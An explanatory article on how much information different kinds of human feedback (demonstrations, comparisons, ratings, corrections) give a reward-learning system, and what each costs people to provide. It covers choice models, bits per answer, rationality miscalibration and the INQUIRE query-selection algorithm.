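# How much different kinds of human feedback tell a learning system, and what they cost people to give

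## What feedback tells a learner and what it costs the person

Many machine-learning systems learn what to do from people, because for most tasks nobody can write down a complete rule for doing them well. People can do the task themselves, choose between two attempts, score a single attempt, repair it, or explain what is wrong with it. Researchers call these feedback types. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune a language model or another system towards outputs that people judge to be better. Choices between two outputs dominate RLHF so thoroughly that people often use the name as if it covered nothing else, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

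The value of a kind of feedback depends on how much it reveals about the person's wishes and how much effort it takes to give. Feedback that reveals more usually takes more effort. Guiding a robot through a whole movement produces a long, detailed record, but it is slow and tiring. Picking the better of two video clips takes seconds and records only which clip the person preferred. Weighing information against effort requires a way to measure each.

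### One task and the answers a person can give

Suppose a robot arm has to set a cup of coffee down on a table where somebody is working. The arm can already move, but it can't distinguish good movements from bad ones. It has no basis for choosing between the shortest path and a wider one around the person, or for choosing how close to the table top to travel. A trajectory is the sequence of states (where the arm and cup are) and actions (how the arm moves next) in one complete attempt.

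The person could guide the arm through the movement by hand, which is a demonstration. With a language model, a demonstration is an answer that the person writes. The person could instead watch two attempts and say which is better, which is a comparison. Putting more than two attempts in order is a ranking. In a rating, the person scores a single attempt, or simply approves or rejects it. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use a scale from 1 to 10 for ratings, and they remark that comparisons owe much of their popularity to the assumption that people find relative judgments easier than absolute scores.

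A correction starts from something the system has done, whereas a demonstration needs no earlier attempt. For example, a robot arm heads for a laptop, the person pushes it aside, and the changed trajectory is better than the old one. The person might also add a rationale, which is a reason for the label, such as "too close to my keyboard". Rationales can be free text, ticked boxes, or highlighted passages.

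All of these answers are evidence about the same hidden reward function, which scores any trajectory by how well it meets the person's wishes. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of a few features of the movement. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) works through such a case for a robot arm, with three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a person. The learner knows the features but not the weights. Setting the weights by hand is difficult because a designer who raises the weight on efficiency to smooth the movement in one room may find the arm passing too close to someone in another. So the learner starts from a list of candidate weightings, 1,371 in this case, and uses each answer to update how probable each candidate is.

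### How people choose when they are not perfect

An answer can shift those probabilities only if the learner has some model of how people arrive at answers. If people never erred, every answer would be a hard constraint, and the learner could strike out each candidate that disagreed with it. People do err, and they err more when the options are nearly as good as each other. The usual model builds this in. The probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β × reward of c), or written out:

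P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every available option c′)

Here r is the person's true reward function and β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick any option. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. If one attempt with the cup scores one point more than another, a person with β = 1 prefers it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 prefers it 95% of the time.

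Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by assuming a person who settles for "good enough", falling short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the exponential one adds the fewest further assumptions, and each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. Because β always appears multiplied by the reward, doubling every reward and halving β changes nothing. A β from one study therefore means little in another that scales its rewards differently.

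A comparison is this model with two options:

P(A over B) = exp(β × r(A)) / (exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B)))

This is called the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards.

A demonstration fits the same formula, but the options are all the trajectories the person could have performed. If the arm's movement has ten steps with five possible moves at each, there are about 9.8 million trajectories, and by guiding the arm along one of them the person implicitly rejects the rest. Nobody lists these options. This helps the learner because the person does the searching, but the learner has to guess which trajectories were available. If it guesses wrong, it will draw the wrong conclusion about the reward. For example, it may not account for the person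 being unable to reach around the lamp. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead treats a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time, because nobody can pick a whole trajectory in advance when the results of actions are partly random.

Corrections and ratings need a little more interpretation. With a correction, the options are all the pushes the person might have given the robot's arm. With approval or rejection, Jeon and colleagues take the options to be the trajectory the robot performed and the one the person expected, because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. A thumbs-up may therefore mean that the robot moved well or that the person expected it to do badly.

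The value of β can differ between types of feedback. Steering a many-jointed arm is harder than choosing between two clips, so the same person may steer almost at random but choose reliably. Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative type of feedback depends on β.

### Measuring information in bits

The unit for all this comes from Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy:

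H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit. The 1,371 candidate weightings for the robot arm, if all are equally likely, have an entropy of log₂ 1,371, or about 10.4 bits. Certainty has an entropy of zero. Each bit that the learner gains is worth one halving of the list of candidates.

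A query is one request to a person for feedback. Its information gain is the expected reduction in the entropy of the reward function after the person answers. This is an expectation because the learner must choose the query before receiving the answer.

Take a yes/no question that splits the candidates into two equally likely halves. A person who never erred would supply exactly 1 bit. A person who is right with probability p supplies 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a two-way outcome with probabilities p and 1 − p. For someone who is right 90% of the time,

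H(0.9) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

and the answer carries about 0.53 bits. At 75% it carries only 0.19. Ten per cent of errors thus cost nearly half the information, which surprises most people at first. The reason is that the learner does not know which answers are the wrong ones. Shannon made the point with a telegraph line that garbles one symbol in a hundred: each symbol then carries 0.919 bits, not 0.99. If the line is so noisy that the output is pure chance, half the symbols still come out right, and yet the line carries nothing. For a yes/no channel with a fixed error rate, 1 − H(p) is a ceiling, as *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) sets out, and no cleverer choice of questions will lift it.

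In the choice model, a person picks the better of two options 90% of the time when β times the gap in reward is about 2.2, and 75% of the time when it is about 1.1. Halving either the gap or β therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 75%, which cuts the information in each answer by nearly two-thirds. The learner then needs almost three answers to gain as much information as it would from one answer at 90% accuracy.

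This is why hard questions tell a learner little for the effort they take. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Asking Easy Questions* with a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, a robot that tries only to divide the possibilities in half will ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues rewrite information gain as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the uncertainty the person would have even knowing their own wishes. A good question makes the first high and keeps the second low. In the 90% example, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0.47, so the difference is again 0.53.

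### A long answer can say little about the reward

The number of bits in a response can differ from the number it gives about the reward function. In an extreme case from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot shows a person the same trajectory twice and asks which is better. The reply is a full bit of data because the robot cannot predict it at all, but it gives no information about what the person wants.

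This confusion does the most damage with demonstrations. Writing down one of the 9.8 million trajectories in the cup example takes about 23 bits. Identifying one of the 1,371 candidate weightings takes only 10.4 bits, so more than half of the record must be redundant or irrelevant, and usually the fraction is larger. Suppose that, from this starting position in this room, the 1,371 candidates have only four different best movements. Then even a flawless demonstration can show only which of four groups contains the true weighting, which is at most 2 bits. Two well-chosen comparisons, answered without error, could yield as much. If the person's hand trembled, the record would take more bits to describe, but the reward would be harder to infer from it.

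*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) formalises this limit. A demonstration ranks the chosen trajectory above others that begin in the same state, and a correction also shares its starting state with the attempt it repairs. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, including two that begin in different places. The paper proves that comparisons can therefore narrow the set of possible reward functions further than demonstrations or corrections can. The theorem concerns which constraints each type can impose, not how much a learner gains from the first few answers, and early on a demonstration can easily teach more than a comparison. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a small grid with a rug in the way. A comparison between two paths that both reached the goal ruled out rewards that favoured walking on the rug, but left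 open whether the goal was worth reaching. One demonstration ruled out those rewards and also showed that the robot should reach the goal.

### Measuring what an answer costs

The simplest way to measure how much work feedback takes a person is to count the queries they answer. Counting needs no equipment, but it gives a two-second click the same weight as a ten-minute demonstration.

Measuring feedback in minutes shows which kinds take longer to give. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares methods by multiplying the number of queries by the average time each kind took, because a label takes less time than a comparison. Researchers still have to decide which minutes to count. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items in each of two sets of material. Each judgment was timed from when the person opened the item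 to when they settled on a rating, excluding idle pauses longer than 30 seconds. Judgments took about 56 seconds on average, and explaining the judgment aloud afterwards took around five minutes more. Excluding long pauses gives a fair picture of active work, but it understates what an employer who pays by the hour would spend.

The third measure of cost is money, paid either for the time spent or per answer. Unlike time, money reflects who gives the feedback, because an hour of a physician's time costs far more than an hour of a crowd worker's.

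Workload is the mental and physical effort of answering, and it can differ greatly between two people who spend the same amount of time. The standard questionnaire for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the procedure that *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes, people rate each of the six from 0 to 100 and choose, for each of the 15 possible pairs, which one contributed more to their load. Those choices set the weights used to average the ratings into a final score. Because each person sets their own weights, the score measures the load as that person felt it.

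Sometimes a single scale is more useful than the total. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports a physical demand of 3.8 for people who answered comparisons about a robot's behaviour and 31.7 for people who corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. Each group had only 12 people, and the second group came from an earlier study, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Answering comparisons also did not detectably increase mental workload.

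Researchers who distrust questionnaires can use a second task instead. The person gives feedback while responding to a simple signal, for instance by pressing a key whenever a light comes on. Slower reactions mean that giving the feedback takes more attention.

### Information per unit of cost

The number that matters for choosing a feedback type is the expected bits gained per unit of expected cost, which *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the information rate. The learner in that study had to work out which words people regard as positive and which as negative, so it was inferring a classifier rather than a reward function, but the arithmetic is the same. The study compared three queries: labeling one word; picking the most positive (or most negative) of four words and labeling it; and ranking all four and marking where the positive ones end. The last has 120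 possible answers (24 orders times five places for the dividing line), so it can yield at most about 6.9 bits. Response times came from models fitted to crowd workers' answers, and the number of queries came from simulated annotators built from human data. The total time in the final column is the product of the two.

| Query | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Total minutes |
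|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four and mark the dividing line | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking requires far fewer queries than the other kinds of feedback, but it takes slightly more total time than picking one of four because people need much longer to put four words in order than to choose one. A plain label is the quickest answer to give, but learning from labels takes the most human effort overall. Researchers argue over what to count because the choice can change which kind of feedback looks best.

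The theoretical ceilings predicted the reduction in queries fairly well here. Moving from labels to rankings raised the ceiling 6.9-fold and cut the number of queries by the same factor. This match may not hold elsewhere, because the ceilings don't include the effect of mistakes, and people make more mistakes on harder tasks.

Bits per minute cannot be compared directly across tasks, because each bit halves a list of candidates that the researcher wrote. Jeon and colleagues used 1,371 candidate rewards for their robot arm, while Ghosal and colleagues used 1,000 for their simulated grids, which left about 10 bits to learn in the grids. Doubling the number of candidates adds a bit to the total without any change in what the person wants. Some bits also make no difference to how well the system performs. At the end of the robot-arm case, several candidate weightings remained, but all of them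 produced equally good movements in all four settings studied, so further questions would have provided more information without improving the movements in those settings.

The bits from two feedback types can be compared when both are used on the same task and start from the same list of candidates. Researchers often don't calculate bits when they work with real people and large models. The nearest substitute, shown in the table's last column, is how much human time, money or effort each type needs to bring the system to the same level of performance.

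## Simulated teachers: which kind of query carries the most information

Researchers often use simulated teachers because it is easier to calculate how many bits an answer carries about a person's wishes when those wishes are known in advance. They choose a reward function, hide it from the learner, and write a program that answers queries according to it, with an error rate they can set. They can then put every type of query to the same teacher and see which one narrows down the possible reward functions fastest. These experiments measure the information in an answer, but not the effort, time or money it would take to get that answer from a person.

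### Every answer as a choice from a set

The choice model treats every answer as a pick from a set of options. Some answers are not themselves trajectories, so Jeon and colleagues add a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour. With an emergency stop, for example, the person can press the button or leave it alone. Pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot stops and stays where it is, and leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. A stop therefore counts as a comparison in which the person prefers the first trajectory to the second. The rule also covers spoken instructions. "Avoid the rug" stands for all the paths that stay off the rug, and the person chose it over other things they could have said.

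If the teacher never errs and the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison makes one straight cut through the space of possible weights, and the learner discards everything on one side. A demonstration makes a cut for every path the person could have taken but didn't. Corrections fall in between. In the rug example from Jeon and colleagues, a correction ruled out nearly the same rewards as a demonstration, but like the comparison it did not determine the value of the goal, because every corrected path still ended there.

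Another experiment used grids of 25 by 25 squares, in which the reward depended on the colour of each square. The learner asked ten queries, using only demonstrations, only comparisons, or whichever of the two it expected to rule out more possible rewards at each step. The results are averages over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations ruled out many possible rewards at first and then very few. Comparisons started more slowly but left a smaller set of possible rewards at the end. The learner that could use both did best, choosing demonstrations early and comparisons later.

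Demonstrations probably stopped adding information because, after a few rounds, most of the remaining candidate rewards had the same best path. A comparison can still distinguish between them because it can involve two mediocre paths. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proved that comparisons are the most informative in the long run, but found a similar reversal. With only five queries of each type, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards and emergency stops ruled out the fewest.

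Both results assume teachers who make no mistakes, and both count a demonstration and a comparison as one query each. Jeon and colleagues note that the cost of a person's time would be easy to add to the calculation, but they didn't add it. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also points out that there may be infinitely many possible demonstrations to choose from, so a learner often can't apply the choice formula to them directly.

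### Reliable teachers should demonstrate, unreliable ones should compare

Ghosal and colleagues studied simulated teachers who do make mistakes. Their simulated worlds were 10-by-10 grids with squares in four colours and a goal in the bottom right corner. Each of the 1,000 candidate reward functions assigned a value to each colour, and all had the same overall size so that β had a fixed meaning.

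The study covered three types of feedback. The probability of a demonstration is the product of one factor for each move:

P(move a in state s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β × Q(s, b)) over every available move b)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of making move a in state s, which includes the immediate reward and what the person can expect to collect afterwards. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. For an emergency stop, the person sees the path the robot plans to take and picks the step at which to halt it:

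P(stop at step t) = exp(β × reward up to t) / (sum of exp(β × reward up to k) over every step k)

For each value of β, the researchers looked for the most informative query of each type and calculated its expected information gain. They gave the teacher the same β for all three types, so no type had the advantage of being easier to answer. Demonstrations carried the most information when β was high, but comparisons carried more when β was low, even though a person giving a demonstration picks from many more options.

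To see why, suppose there are four equally likely reward functions and 32 options. Each reward function gives 1 point to a different option and 0 points to the other 31. Four options are therefore worth a point under one of the reward functions, and the remaining 28 are worth nothing under any of them. The learner needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information to identify the true reward function.

In a demonstration, the person may choose any of the 32 options. With β = 1, they choose their favourite with probability e / (e + 31), or about 8%. They choose one of the 28 worthless options 83% of the time, and the learner gains nothing from that choice because it was equally likely under all four reward functions. On average, a demonstration provides 0.03 bits.

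In a comparison, the learner can leave out the worthless options and show two of the four favourites. Half the time, one of them is the person's own favourite, and the person picks it with probability 73%. Otherwise, the person likes neither and picks at random. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit before the learner sees it. If the learner already knew the person's reward function, it would be 0.84 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, or 0.92 on average. The comparison therefore provides the difference, 0.08 bits, which is almost three times as much as the demonstration.

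The same calculation for other values of β gives the following results.

| β | Chance of demonstrating the favourite | Bits per demonstration | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.54 | 0.47 |
| Infinite | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Demonstrations become more informative than comparisons at a β of about 2.35. A comparison can't provide more than half a bit here, however careful the person is, because half of the time it involves two options that are worthless to the person. At low β, the worthless options make demonstrations much less informative. If only the four favourites were available, a demonstration at β = 1 would provide 0.17 bits, about twice as much as a comparison. A large set of options therefore makes demonstrations more informative when the teacher is careful, but less informative when the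 teacher is erratic.

Ghosal and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more elaborate example, in which rewards can differ along several directions and each direction has two extreme options and many mild ones. Comparisons help by removing the mild options, which reveal less. But the learner must guess which direction to ask about, and a wrong guess wastes the question. When there was only one direction to ask about, comparisons were better at every value of β.

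These figures are per query. At β = 5, a demonstration carries 3.3 times as many bits as a comparison, so it provides more bits per minute only if it takes less than 3.3 times as long. If a comparison takes 10 seconds, a demonstration has to take less than 33 seconds at β = 5, or less than about four seconds at β = 1.

### Assuming too much reliability does more harm than assuming too little

The learner usually doesn't know β. Many systems set it to 1 for every type of feedback, or leave it out of the formula, which has the same effect. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β is much worse than underestimating it.

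Suppose the true reward function puts option A one point above option B, and a rival reward function scores them equally. The person has β = 1 and so picks B by mistake 27% of the time. The learner updates the odds of the true reward function against its rival after every answer:

- If the learner correctly assumes β = 1, each A multiplies the odds by 1.46 and each B multiplies them by 0.54. Since there are almost three A's for every B, the odds rise.
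- If it assumes β = 10, each A doubles the odds, but a single B divides them by about 11,000. It takes 14 A's to repair the damage, and the next B will usually arrive long before that. The learner soon becomes nearly certain that the person is indifferent between A and B.
- If it assumes β = 0.1, each answer moves the odds by about 5% in one direction or the other. The odds still rise, but slowly.

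Ghosal and colleagues prove the general version. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function stays among the best explanations of the answers whatever β the learner assumes. If the person does make a mistake, the probability that the true reward function assigns to that answer shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. The learner also becomes more confident as the assumed β grows, so it is most certain when a mistake has misled it most. When the right β is uncertain, they recommend assuming a lower value.

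That advice is sound for interpreting answers, but it is less safe when the learner also decides what to ask. In one simulation, the teacher's true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. A learner that assumed a β of 1 for all three types undervalued comparisons, and most of the benefit of knowing the right values came from choosing better queries. Algorithms that choose their own queries, such as INQUIRE, therefore depend on a separate estimate of β for each type of feedback.

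### Fitting β to real answers

Ghosal and colleagues propose calibration as a remedy. The researcher gives the person a known reward function, such as a list of how many points each colour is worth, and asks them to give feedback as if those points reflected their own wishes. The learner then picks the value of β that makes the answers most probable. In simulations with four practice reward functions and five answers for each, the estimate of β was off by about 0.05 on average.

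People also make systematic mistakes, so the researchers simulated biased teachers. Some gave too little weight to later rewards, and others paid attention only to the most intense moments. Fitting β helped with both biases, even though it described neither correctly. Regret is 0 if the learner does as well as it would knowing the true reward function, and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. For teachers with both biases, regret was 0.37 when the learner assumed β = 1 and 0.11 when it fitted β. A learner with an exact model of the biases reached 0.05.

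Fitting β didn't help with optimistic teachers, who overestimate the chance that a move will turn out well. For some strengths of this bias, no reward function in the set made the teacher's behaviour look like ordinary noisy choice. Wrong beliefs about how the world responds will distort a demonstration, because the person has to plan, but they needn't distort a comparison between two finished attempts, where there is nothing left to predict.

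The researchers then tried calibration on seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, always with the points on screen. The learner fitted β to the answers for four reward functions, then tried to infer the fifth. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was clearer when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). Fitting β made no detectable difference with comparisons alone, because people answered them almost perfectly.

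The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose, so the study doesn't show that people are generally better at comparing than at demonstrating. The game ran at six steps per second, and if the person didn't press a key in time, the marker kept sliding in its last direction. For comparisons, people could take as long as they wanted, and they saw both paths drawn on the map with a count of the steps spent on each colour. The study is good evidence that a learner should adjust to differences in reliability, but the size of the difference came from the interface.

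The researchers also did not measure the time or effort that either type took, which they list as future work. Surprisingly, demonstrating may well have taken less time than studying two paths, because an attempt had at most 25 steps and so a demonstration lasted about four seconds once it began. A different interface would have changed how reliable the demonstrations were and how long they took.

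### What no amount of feedback can reveal

The results so far concern how fast a learner narrows the possibilities, but there is also a limit to how far it can narrow them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each type of feedback leaves undecided even when the learner has an unlimited supply. The learner can't distinguish between two reward functions that would lead a person to give exactly the same answers.

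One way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour is potential shaping. Attach any number Φ to each state, and define

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. This pays the robot for entering some states and charges it the same amount, adjusted for delay, when it leaves. Over a complete trajectory the payments cancel, except for a constant that depends on the starting state. Since every path from a given start gains or loses the same amount, the person demonstrates the same path as before. Demonstrations can't reveal whether the robot's reward near the lamp is a true preference or a loan that it repays two steps later.

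If the person compares short fragments of trajectories, down to single steps, the rewards added by potential shaping no longer cancel, so the learner can detect them. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons determine the reward of every possible step when the person's answers have the noise assumed by the choice model. Comparisons of complete trajectories leave some potential shaping undetected.

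This result depends on the person making mistakes. Someone who never errs chooses A over B whether A is slightly or vastly better, so their answers reveal only the order of the options. Someone with β = 1 who chooses A 73% of the time must value it one point more than B, and at 95% the gap must be about three points. Mistakes also make demonstrations more informative, because how often someone makes the second-best move shows how much worse it is than the best one.

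This is consistent with the calculation in which a 10% error rate removed almost half of the information in an answer. Errors make each answer less informative, but if the same question is repeated endlessly, the error rate reveals the size of the preference. In practice, nobody will answer the same comparison hundreds of times, and the method works only if the learner knows β and people's errors follow the choice formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of a preference.

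The strength of a preference matters whenever outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person prefers a quick delivery of coffee to a slow one, and a slow one to a spill. To choose between the slow route and a quick route with a 5% risk of spilling, a robot needs information about how much worse the spill is, not just the order of the three outcomes. For this reason, even error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best behaviour in some environments. Most of the other types of data that Skalse and colleagues studied, including demonstrations, are enough to identify it as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned.

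Demonstrations are much less dependable if the environment changes. A person giving a demonstration considers the average result of each move, and the learner can recover at most that average. Suppose a move ends on the carpet half the time and on the tiles half the time. The learner can't tell from demonstrations how the reward is divided between carpet and tiles. On a more slippery floor the proportions change, so the old average can't be used to predict the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on where a move ends up, the learned reward may take any value for moves whose effects differ in the new environment.

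Combining types of feedback removes ambiguity only if the types leave different things undecided. In a single environment, most types leave similar things undecided, so Skalse and colleagues expect more benefit from collecting feedback in several environments. Their theorems describe only the ambiguity that remains after infinitely many answers, so a type that eventually leaves less ambiguity can still be less informative over the first twenty answers.

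### Six types of feedback with 10,000 items each

Calculating bits exactly requires a short list of candidate rewards. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to predict the reward, train an agent on those predictions, and measure how well the agent performs. Metz and colleagues did this in 2025 for six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. In six, a body such as a swimmer or a humanoid learned to move; three involved driving, and one a robot arm.

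Each environment had a known reward function, and the simulated feedback came from that function and from agents already trained on it. The researchers collected 10,000 segments of behaviour, usually 50 steps long, from agents at different stages of training. They produced the feedback as follows:

- For ratings, they divided the range of total rewards into ten equal intervals and scored each segment from 1 to 10.
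- For comparisons, they marked the segment with the higher total reward as better and left out pairs that were nearly equal.
- For corrections, expert agents started from the same state as a segment, and the researchers kept the best new attempt if it beat the original.
- For demonstrations, they used these expert attempts without the originals.
- For descriptions, they grouped similar states and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave each cluster its average reward.
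- For descriptive preferences, they compared two such clusters.

Without noise, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally trained the best agents, though demonstrations were best for the swimmer. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons in every environment, which challenges the habit of using comparisons by default. In three environments, some types produced agents as good as the experts. In others, including the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", agents trained on any of the feedback types did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

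Descriptions were the least affected by noise. Reward predictions learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward as noise increased. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly those trained on corrections. The researchers suspect that the noise stopped the network from giving weight to tiny differences between segments.

The two studies define noise differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that comparisons are the better choice for unreliable teachers. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who chooses badly among the available moves. Metz and colleagues took finished expert demonstrations and added random disturbances to the recorded states and actions. For comparisons, they disturbed the underlying rewards, which mostly reverses choices between options with similar rewards, and they acknowledge that real people also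 misclick and misunderstand. Equal noise settings across feedback types therefore don't represent a person who is equally reliable at each type.

The training method also affects the ranking. The network learned from demonstrations by treating each one as better than a segment of random behaviour. This is a much weaker assumption than the one in the choice model, where a demonstration is better than everything else the person could have done. A poor result for demonstrations may therefore reflect how the network used them. The accuracy of the reward predictions was also a poor guide to their usefulness. For the humanoid, predictions learned from demonstrations correlated weakly with the true reward, yet agents trained on them performed nearly as well as the experts.

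Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions from all six types. For one of the running bodies, the average did as well as the best single type, but for another it did no better than a typical one. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead infers a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, using a separate probability formula for each. This worked better than learning from any one type, and the resulting agents performed better when the environment changed.

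Giving each type 10,000 items is a fair way to compare training data, but it doesn't measure the effort people would need to provide it. A person has to watch two segments to compare them but only one to give a rating. A demonstration requires controlling a body with many joints, which most people couldn't do. If a comparison took five seconds and a demonstration took a minute, 10,000 comparisons would take about 14 hours and 10,000 demonstrations about 167 hours.

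Descriptions are the most extreme case. Each one is the exact average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions, which the computer calculates from the true reward function. A person would have to work out what the members of the cluster have in common and then give the cluster a numerical rating. Descriptions trained the best agents, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that they are hard to collect in practice, so the effort they require from people is less well known than for any other type.

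Reducing the number of items hurt ratings and descriptions more than comparisons. Part of that loss may be an artefact, because the researchers calculated the rating intervals and the clusters from the full dataset before sampling. Even so, a project that can collect only a few hundred answers may get a different ranking of feedback types from one with 10,000. Which type takes the least time and effort for a given result depends on how long real people take to answer and how tired they get, which researchers have measured in experiments with human teachers.

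## INQUIRE: choosing the next question by information and cost

Demonstrations tend to teach a learner most at the start and comparisons more later on, so it helps if the learner can switch between them. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that decides before each query which type of feedback to request and exactly what to ask. It can choose among demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes/no ratings, and can take into account what each type costs the person. But the researchers made up the costs in their experiments and used them in a way that understates the cost of high-cost queries.

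### How the algorithm picks a query

The reward function is again a weighted sum of features. INQUIRE starts with a set of random candidate weightings, then goes through the same steps for every query:

1. It generates a set of trajectories from the robot's current starting state by choosing actions at random. This sample stands in for everything the robot or the person could do.
2. It calculates the reward of each trajectory under each candidate, and from that the probability of each answer to each possible query.
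3. It finds the query with the highest expected information gain for each type of feedback.
4. It divides each of these gains by a penalty for the cost of that type, and asks the query with the highest result.
5. It adds the answer to its record and adjusts the candidates to fit everything the person has said so far.

With M candidates, the information gain is

gain = (1/M) × sum over every candidate w and answer c of P(c | w) × log₂(P(c | w) / P(c))

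Here P(c | w) is the probability that a person with weighting w gives answer c, and P(c) is the average of that probability over all candidates. If the probability that the person chooses trajectory A is 0.9 under half the candidates and 0.1 under the other half, the gain is 0.53 bits, the same as for a yes/no answer that is right 90% of the time. If the probability is 0.9 under every candidate, the gain is zero because neither answer would favour one candidate over another.

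To fit all four types into one framework, Fitzgerald and colleagues treat each answer as accepting some trajectories and rejecting others:

| Query | What the person does | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs any trajectory | The demonstrated trajectory | All other sampled trajectories |
| Comparison | Picks one of two trajectories | The chosen trajectory | The other one |
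| Correction | Improves the robot's trajectory | The improved trajectory | The original |
| Yes/no rating | Says yes | The trajectory shown | All other sampled trajectories |
| Yes/no rating | Says no | All other sampled trajectories | The trajectory shown |

The probability of an answer is the sum of exp(β × reward) over the accepted trajectories, divided by the same sum over both the accepted and rejected trajectories. The researchers set β to 20 for every type of feedback after some trial and error.

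This treatment overstates what a "yes" tells the learner. It counts a "yes" as if the person had demonstrated that trajectory and turned down all the others, but the simulated teacher said yes to any trajectory in the best quarter. For corrections, the published formula gives the probability that each possible correction would beat the original, and these probabilities don't add up to 1. Unless the software rescales them, the information gain for a correction is not a true number of bits and is probably too high.

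The candidate weights are also approximate. After each answer, INQUIRE restarts them at random and moves each one towards the weights that best explain the answers so far. It deliberately stops early to keep the candidates spread out (Callaghan, 2023, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*). The estimated information gains therefore depend partly on when it stops.

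### Usually one demonstration, then comparisons

The researchers tested INQUIRE with simulated teachers who never made mistakes. Each run had 20 queries, and there were four domains:

- **Parameter estimation** has eight hidden weights and no robot. Each "trajectory" is a guess at the weights. The researchers switched demonstrations off here because a demonstration would give away the answer.
- **The linear dynamical system** is a simple control problem in which a robot moves towards a goal position. It also has eight weights.
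- **Lunar Lander** is a game in which a spacecraft has to land upright on a pad. It has four weights, for features such as speed and angle.
- **Pizza arrangement** involves choosing where to put the next topping, when the teacher wants evenly spaced toppings on the left half only. It has four weights.

When every type of feedback cost the same, INQUIRE requested one demonstration in each of the last three domains and then switched to comparisons, with an occasional extra demonstration in Lunar Lander. In parameter estimation, it requested 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. Corrections probably stayed useful for so long there because a correction in that domain is a better guess at the weights themselves.

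INQUIRE can't choose the robot's starting state. In one version of the experiments, all 20 queries began from the same state, and further demonstrations added very little because the learner could already predict them. In the robot-arm example with only four different best movements, every candidate remaining after one flawless demonstration predicts the same second demonstration, so the second provides 0 bits. A comparison between two worse movements can still provide up to 1 bit. A new starting position would make demonstrations useful again, because candidates that predict the same best path from one place may predict different paths from another.

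INQUIRE learned better on average than learners restricted to a single type of feedback, and its advantage was clearest when the starting state never changed. It also beat a fixed schedule of three demonstrations followed by comparisons, but that schedule used an older method for choosing comparisons, so the result doesn't show how much INQUIRE gained from switching types. The learner that used only comparisons is a better test because, like INQUIRE, it chose them by information gain.

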